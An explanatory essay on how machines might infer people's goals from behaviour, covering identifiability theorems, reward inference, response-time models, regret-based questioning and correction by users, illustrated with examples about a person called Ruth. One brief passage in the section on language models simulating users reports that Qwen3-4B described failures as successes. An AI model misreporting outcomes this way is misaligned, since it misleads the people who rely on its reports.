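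Their method relied on the transfer assumption, that a person plans "in the same way for sufficiently similar environments", which they called strong. They also tried a version without known rewards, in which the network first learned to imitate a perfect planner. This amounts to assuming that people are close to rational. When they skipped this step and trained the network and the rewards together, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum. Yet the same network predicted the moves of perfectly rational people in rearranged grids better than the one trained on known rewards, getting 72 per cent of moves right instead of 62. It had learned to predict behaviour even though the rewards it inferred were almost entirely wrong, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows.

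*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) skips the response model and trains a program to go directly from behaviour to reward. The main experiments used a simulated robot arm and 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. In one test, the arm was supposed to move an object, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching towards the destination, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal, against 90 per cent for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that copied the gestures made no progress.

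The program also handled arms that reached for the wrong place, as long as the mistake followed a rule that let the program work out the goal, such as always reaching for the goal's mirror image. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the program did at least as well as their own method for every type of person.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a suitable network, their method becomes as accurate as the behaviour allows. This holds for any kind of behaviour, provided behaviour in use comes from the same distribution as behaviour in training, which is again the transfer assumption. The assumption was true in the experiments because the researchers programmed both the arms and the rewards. On the harder of two tasks, with badly misleading demonstrations, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.50 when the program had 80 training tasks instead of 1,280. Few people could supply even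 80 tasks in which someone else knows exactly what they want.

A person may also still be learning what she likes, which makes her early choices poor evidence of her goal. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what a machine can infer about her preferences under each of two assumptions. Their work is purely theoretical, and it specifies the model of how she responds instead of learning it.

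The weaker assumption is that her average loss compared with the best option shrinks to zero over time. The machine can then learn which option is best, but nothing general about the others. Suppose Ruth always watches thrillers. She loses nothing whether she enjoys only thrillers or enjoys all films equally, so her choices fit both possibilities.

The stronger assumption is that she is noisily rational and her estimate of each option's value approaches the true value. If she ends up watching thrillers twice as often as comedies, the machine can then infer that thrillers are worth log(2)/β more to her. Comparing how often she chooses each option reveals all her values up to an added constant, provided the machine knows β. Both assumptions can fail for someone with confirmation bias, who may stay with an inferior option forever.

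*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether a fitted model carries over from one setting to another. Three language models played three games about money and the environment. The researchers estimated how much weight each language model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated how reliably it chose, how much it discounted later rounds, how often it looked only one round ahead, how inclined it was to repeat its last move, and how often it chose at random.

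What they learned in one game usually carried over to the others. Without further fitting, it generally predicted choices at least as accurately as assuming that the language models acted perfectly on their instructions. But fifteen choice tests gave different results from the games. When the language models had no instructions about what to value, the tests suggested that they cared about a partner's payoff as much as their own, while in the games they gave it almost no weight. A machine calibrated on the tests would have mispredicted their choices in the games.

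Abels and colleagues also gave the language models 24 different sets of priorities. When the language models were told to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on it averaged 0.985 in one game and 0.423 in another. They may not have fully adopted the goal in the second game, or the response model may have produced an inaccurate estimate from their choices. The same doubt applies to calibration with people, who don't always adopt the goals researchers assign them.

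The estimates also depended on assumed formulas for preferences and mistakes, and on priors that favoured careful planning. The researchers state that fitting preferences and mistakes together "does not establish a unique separation" between them.

### Do response times help?

The machine can also measure how long Ruth takes to make each choice. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out in *Time Will Tell* that noisy choices alone can't reveal which option someone prefers unless we assume something about the noise. Suppose Ruth prefers cake to a bun by 1 unit on 60 days out of 100, and prefers the bun by 3 units on the other 40. She picks cake more often, although the bun is worth 0.6 units more to her on average.

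Response times can expose this if she decides faster when the difference is larger. Her bun choices will then be quick and her cake choices slow, so the machine should not count them equally. If she had instead chosen the cake more often than the bun within every possible time limit, the cake would have to be worth more on average, because for each strong preference for the bun she would have had one at least as strong for the cake. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a simple condition on response times lets choices reveal preferences without any assumption about how the noise is distributed, whereas the search for Ruth's point of indifference needed symmetric noise.

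A more detailed model also separates β from the difference in value. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the difference in value, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. A more careful person has a higher threshold, and β is twice the threshold. Both versions of Ruth in this table choose cake over a bun 88 per cent of the time, but one takes four times as long to decide.

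| Difference in value | Threshold | β | Average time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.76 |

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies this model to the comparisons that train chatbots. The paper proves that a program can adapt to every new kind of person from choices and response times together, but not from choices alone. It assumes that everyone has the same threshold. *ResponseRank* (2025) relies on the model's prediction that people decide faster when their preferences are stronger, and cites earlier work in which response times improved predictions of people's choices in new tasks.

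These gains depend on what makes people slow or fast. Ruth may take longer because the text is long or her phone rings. In Xing's account of inattentive judges, someone who picks a familiar format without reading will also be quick, and a machine would wrongly infer a strong preference from that person's speed.

Response times also can't show whether Ruth chooses what she prefers. If she always picked the option she liked less, she would choose just as quickly when the difference was large. Her timing is part of her response, so the earlier argument about goals that no query can separate applies to it too. Using response times replaces an assumption about noise with one about timing, which researchers can test in tasks where they know what people want.

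### Can a language model predict the answers?

A machine that asks clarifying questions needs a model of how people answer them. REVOIR, the assistant that weighs the value of each question, simulates a user's answers before it asks anything. Language models seem well suited to predicting answers because they are trained on so much writing by and about people. A good one would predict that a polite guest will call a dull meal "lovely", and would assign very little probability to someone who says "cake" whenever she wants soup.

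Abels and colleagues note that studies disagree about how well simulated populations reproduce human behaviour. Their own results also suggest caution, because language models made different choices in the tests than in the games. A simulated Ruth might likewise give an answer about her priorities that doesn't match what the real Ruth would do. The simulation may also be biased, as Qwen3-4B was when it reported failures as successes.

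Biechy and colleagues also tested the same model as an observer, asking it to identify people with confirmation bias from records of their choices and of the forced failures. At best, its confidence scores ranked a biased person above an unbiased one 92 per cent of the time. But its verdicts were right only 68 per cent of the time with the forced version of the test and 55 per cent with the gentler one. The scores captured much of the relevant information, but the model's threshold for classifying someone as biased was in the wrong place. Bila and colleagues' larger models had similar trouble deciding when to ask a question. Calibration on examples with known answers could also help Qwen3-4B set its threshold correctly.

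A machine can also compare the predicted answers with Ruth's real ones and rely less on the language model when it predicts badly. This would catch many mistakes about how she talks. However, even perfect predictions of her answers would provide only the information that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer had from the start. To infer her goal from her answers, the language model would still have to treat some of them as sincere and others as politeness or error. It learned to do that from how other people write about one another.

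## How much must be assumed without proof?

To tell Ruth's goals from her errors, a machine needs beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions, and the machine can't get them from observation.

Researchers can assume the goal instead of the response model. Rawat and Rust describe research on tennis that assumes the server wants to win the game, assigning 1 to a win and 0 to a loss. Economists can then infer players' beliefs from how they play, given some restrictions on what those beliefs can be. Assuming that players want to win seems safe for professionals, but a father playing his small daughter may be trying to lose. If economists assumed he wanted to win, they would infer that he had very odd beliefs about tennis.

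### Money or Bob

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. The five shared cards are the seven of hearts, the ten of clubs, the ten of spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds two more kings, giving her three kings and two tens. Bob could hold any of 990 pairs of cards, and only the two remaining tens would beat her, but he has been betting as if he had them. Alice could fold and give up the hand, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards.

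A poker player who calls Bob's bet may want money and trust the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him with a big win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is rational for either. Armstrong and Mindermann then imagine that we can read the procedure that produced her choice.

| | If Alice wants money | If Alice wants Bob |
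|---|---|---|
| She estimates her chance of winning from | The cards | Bob's behaviour |
| She calls if that chance is | Above one half | Below one half |
| In this hand the estimate is | 99.9%, so she calls | Low, so she calls |

How a person arrives at an action reveals something about her goals that the action alone does not. This is consistent with the 2017 theorem, which covers only what she does.

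But we also have to know what each part of the procedure stands for. Suppose the number in the right-hand column is Bob's chance of winning, not Alice's. The same procedure then describes a woman who wants money and thinks Bob is bluffing. A programmer can label the parts of a program, but a brain has no labels. Neuroscientists might find out what a signal stands for by checking whether it rises when Alice gets better cards. They would still have to assume that she is trying to get what she wants, because someone who wants Bob but always defeats her own purposes could also call whenever she expects to win.

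Armstrong accepts this in the discussion below the online essay *Figuring out what Alice wants*. The essay proposes finding where people mark one outcome as better than another in their mental picture of a situation, and assuming that these marks reflect their preferences. A commenter replies that Alice also has a mental picture of Bob, including his likes and dislikes, so we would need a further assumption to tell which marks are hers.

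The machine must therefore assume something, but how much depends on Ruth's behaviour. If she is noisily rational with a fixed β, it only has to assume that β is positive to tell which end of her scale is good. If her behaviour is less orderly, it must assume more. In *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, Armstrong leaves open whether a few simple assumptions would be enough or many subtle ones would be needed.

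### Why better predictions don't find mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, attributes the difficulty of inferring goals to human error. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he assumes the machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even with these, he thinks it is a wide open problem to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants.

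Suppose Ruth leaves home at ten past eight every day and misses her train one morning in five. A perfect model of her behaviour would predict this, and a machine that copied her would miss just as many trains. Improving on her behaviour requires knowing whether she underestimates the walk or willingly accepts the missed trains for ten more minutes at home. The machine should hurry her up in the first case and leave her alone in the second. Both explanations predict her behaviour equally well, so researchers can't choose between them by predictive accuracy, as they usually would. Christiano calls the model of error "the main affair" because it determines which parts of a person's behaviour the machine should keep and which it should improve on.

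Existing models of error are simple. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that even the noisily rational model assumes a person knows the exact value of every option, which is a strange way to represent someone with limited abilities. Christiano doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals will be any easier than describing their behaviour completely. Under a principled theory, the brain's purpose might well be reproduction, but that is not what Ruth is trying to achieve in the morning.

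Christiano accepts that simple models work in narrow areas where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but they probably won't work for designing a city or running a company. His argument rests on the lack of progress and isn't a proof. It doesn't rule out that a machine could learn about people's errors from their own judgements of what was a mistake.

### Asking people about their own mistakes

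The machine could ask Ruth whether missing the train is a mistake. If she says yes, she may mean it, or she may be giving the answer she thinks a punctual person would give. The machine could then ask whether she is honest about her lapses, but it needs a response model to interpret that answer and the answer to every further question.

People are also bad at judging their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2015 study of this "bias blind spot", and a 1983 study in which the order of survey questions changed how people assessed their own values. Ruth might describe her mistakes differently if a machine asked about her job first.

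Conversation can even make a wrong interpretation harder to correct. In *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, Armstrong imagines an alien who decides that people are sincere when they speak in public with strong emotion, and insincere when they speak calmly in private. She has evidence for this, since people praise the powerful in public, mock them in private, and then obey them. If we take her aside and calmly explain her mistake, she discounts what we say. She may even agree with us, because she thinks private agreement is only a courtesy. If we make an emotional public speech, she notices that we planned it calmly beforehand and concludes that speeches planned this way are insincere too. Armstrong points out that she is right about the speech, but this true addition to her theory makes the false part harder to correct.

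Commenters on the essay suggest that the alien could solve the problem by choosing facts that people have a motive to lie about and checking whether their public or private statements are true. This is a form of calibration, so it still relies on the transfer assumption. Another commenter isn't convinced that calm speech is more sincere, because some people use excitement to express what they would otherwise hold back.

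Ordinary measurement faces a similar regress. To check a thermometer, we need either another thermometer or an assumption, such as that ice always melts at the same temperature under the same pressure. We accept such assumptions because they make many different instruments agree. The machine can also look for agreement among signs of Ruth's goal. She swears when she misses the train, sets an alarm, and tells a friend that she hates being late. If each sign is right about her goal 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. But all three may come from her wish to be a punctual sort of person. If they are always right or wrong together, the majority is still right only 70 per cent of the time.

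The regress ends once the machine assumes that Ruth's considered answers are usually right, because it then doesn't need a separate proof for every further question about her honesty. But the assumption matters more here than it does for thermometers. Anders Celsius originally put the boiling point of water at 0 and the freezing point at 100. Reversing his scale changed only the numbers, whereas a machine that reads Ruth's answers in reverse takes her to the underpass instead of the park.

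### People manage it every day

People routinely infer one another's goals, even from actions that fail, as Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. If a man tugs at a locked door, we can tell he wants to go in. Their program makes similar inferences by assuming that people plan a little, act, and then plan again, so a sensible attempt can still fail.

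In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong suggests that Alice's friends could soon tell whether she wants money or Bob from how she responds when Bob flirts, what she confesses to her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. They can interpret this evidence because they share assumptions about people, such as that drink impairs judgement. Without any such assumptions, an Alice who wants Bob could act in every situation exactly like one who wants money. Armstrong therefore describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". A machine should learn the assumptions that people already share, and then apply them to anyone.

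A commenter objects that these assumptions are no easier to extract than the goals. To learn how Ruth's friend interprets Ruth, the machine has to separate the friend's real method from her mistakes, which is the original problem again. Armstrong agrees but doesn't think the problem is insoluble. Learning the friend's method would also be more widely useful than learning Ruth's goals, because the method applies to other people too.

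For everyday goals, the appeal to shared understanding is convincing. We have no good reason to suspect that the man at the door secretly wants to stay outside. His thanks when we unlock the door don't strictly prove that he wanted to come in, since we use the same assumptions to interpret them. But without those assumptions, we couldn't make sense of anybody.

Unfamiliar choices are different, partly because people have less practice with them and agree less about them. Their judgements may also depend on false beliefs about what a machine can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers a robot that can reach its goal by a short path along a cliff or by a longer, safer one. If Ruth thinks the robot is clumsy, she may prefer the long path even though the robot could easily manage the short one. A machine that ignored her belief might conclude that she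 prefers long paths for their own sake. Ruth's friends know a lot about her, but not what she believes about robots she has never encountered. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting people's feedback, which becomes less reliable as machines grow more capable, by modelling what they believe about a machine's behaviour.

### Knowing enough to act

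A machine may not need to identify the goal in order to help. Let G be the set of goals that are still possible. For each act a, define

worst regret(a) = max over θ in G of [best payoff under θ − payoff of a under θ].

The machine chooses the act whose worst-case regret over the goals in G is smallest. If that regret is at most some small amount ε, the machine can't lose more than ε by acting now, whichever goal in G is true.

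Suppose Ruth wants either tea or coffee, and the machine can fill the kettle or wait. Later the machine finds her in a stuffy room with a half-open window, which she wants either fully open or shut.

| Goals still possible | What the machine does | Payoff under each goal | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee | Fills the kettle | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Tea or coffee | Waits | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Window open or shut | Opens it | 1 and −1 | 2 |
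| Window open or shut | Shuts it | −1 and 1 | 2 |
| Window open or shut | Leaves it half open | 0 and 0 | 1 |

Both drinks need hot water, so the machine can fill the kettle without knowing which one she wants. With the window, it can at best limit its worst regret to 1, half of the maximum, as in the bound from Everitt and colleagues. If asking a question adds 0.1 to its regret and always gets a sincere answer, the worst regret falls to 0.1. But if the machine allows for contrary people, both goals remain possible after any answer, so asking doesn't reduce the worst regret.

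Even the decision to fill the kettle depends on a response model. The machine has ruled out the possibility that Ruth asks for drinks because she doesn't want any. If G still included that possibility, filling the kettle would not be safe. The machine can ignore differences between the remaining goals when they don't affect what it does next, but it needs a response model to determine which goals remain.

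Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, tested how much a machine can leave unknown. Their program asked whether the reward for an action in a given state was above some number. It concentrated on uncertain rewards that often mattered to its current plan or to the rival plan that would make its own look worst. In 20 randomly generated tasks with 50 unknown rewards each, it needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a plan with no regret. By then, the ranges in which the rewards could lie still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width. A program that always asked about the widest range learned more about the rewards, cutting this figure to 15.6 per cent, but reduced regret more slowly.

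In another test, the machine had to share computing resources between two servers. It reduced regret almost to zero with 200 questions, which covered only 12 per cent of the 900 rewards. All the answers in these experiments were simulated and correct, but one wrong answer could rule out Ruth's true goal, as in the search with gambles.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reaches a similar view of chatbots that learn from people's comparisons. This training can produce useful behaviour even though the comparisons only partly identify the reward, but the survey warns against treating the learned reward as a measure of people's welfare unless further assumptions justify doing so.

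### Staying open to correction

A machine can also manage with less knowledge if people can correct it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies a machine that proposes a plan for each of a series of tasks. If a plan falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates what she would have done. The machine keeps a region of possible goals, acts on the goal at its centre, and uses each demonstration to shrink the region. When the goal consists of ten numbers, each demonstration removes at least 4.4 per cent of the region's volume. For a goal with d numbers, the total number of surprises grows at most as d² log(d/ε), however many tasks follow.

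The machine may never identify the goal. If it faces the same task every day, it can copy the first demonstration forever without learning what makes it right. This is good enough until the task changes, and then the worst outcome is another surprise. However, the guarantee requires the person to demonstrate the best behaviour and to notice when the machine falls short. The paper argues that a failure she doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake. That is hard to accept if the machine manages her pension, because she might not notice a failure until she retires.

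Some mistakes cannot be corrected afterwards. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes a machine that starts on a plan straight away but pauses for more information before any action that would destroy options. If Ruth asks it to clear her desk, it can sort her papers into piles at once and check with her before shredding any. But it has to know which options she might care about. If she finds papers by remembering where she left them, sorting them may already have destroyed the arrangement she relied on.

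Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine helping a fully rational person always stays under her supervision. If she makes errors, the machine stays under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants. Lazarski and Fisac's case for giving people control over the outcome also depends on how the machine interprets what they do. Even a method that never estimates the reward can rely on a response model. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) supports its method by proving a limit on how much a person's actions can reveal about her reward, and that limit depends on β.

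### One request or a whole life

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano distinguishes two senses in which a machine might learn what a person wants. A narrow machine learns what she is trying to do at the moment, such as schedule an appointment. An ambitious machine learns her very long-term preferences well enough to keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow.

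If Ruth asks the machine for a dentist's appointment next week, only a few goals are plausible, and she can correct a wrong guess with a phone call. A more ambitious task, such as running her affairs after her death, requires more information about her, including her views on matters she may never have considered, and she won't be there to correct mistakes.

How much a remaining doubt matters depends on what is at stake. Suppose that after calibration the machine still assigns a probability of 0.01 to having Ruth's goal backwards. If a wrong lunch order would waste £10, the expected loss is 10 pence. If wrongly selling her house would cost her £50,000, the expected loss is £500. It makes sense for the machine to order the lunch without asking again, but to ask many more questions before selling the house. If those questions leave the 0.01 unchanged, as more calibration did in the earlier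 example, the machine should let her sell the house herself.

With whole values, there may also be no single answer to find. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, points out that judging one final value against another seems to require some further standard. Ruth can test a route by whether it gets her home, but how she should test whether loyalty to her family matters more than her freedom is much less clear. She may find the two impossible to compare. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if we force someone to choose between options she can't compare, she may pick different ones on different days and look irrational. Under a noisily rational model, she would appear careless or nearly indifferent, although she might care deeply about both.

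A narrow machine avoids most of these difficulties, but it still needs a response model. It considers only a few meanings of "next week" because it assumes that Ruth speaks as other people do. It could also carry out every request correctly and still serve her badly. Suppose she asks for a cake every evening but cares more about losing weight. One cake does little harm, but a year of them may keep her from losing weight. To notice this, the machine would have to consider whether her requests were mistakes, which requires the model of human error that Christiano found missing.
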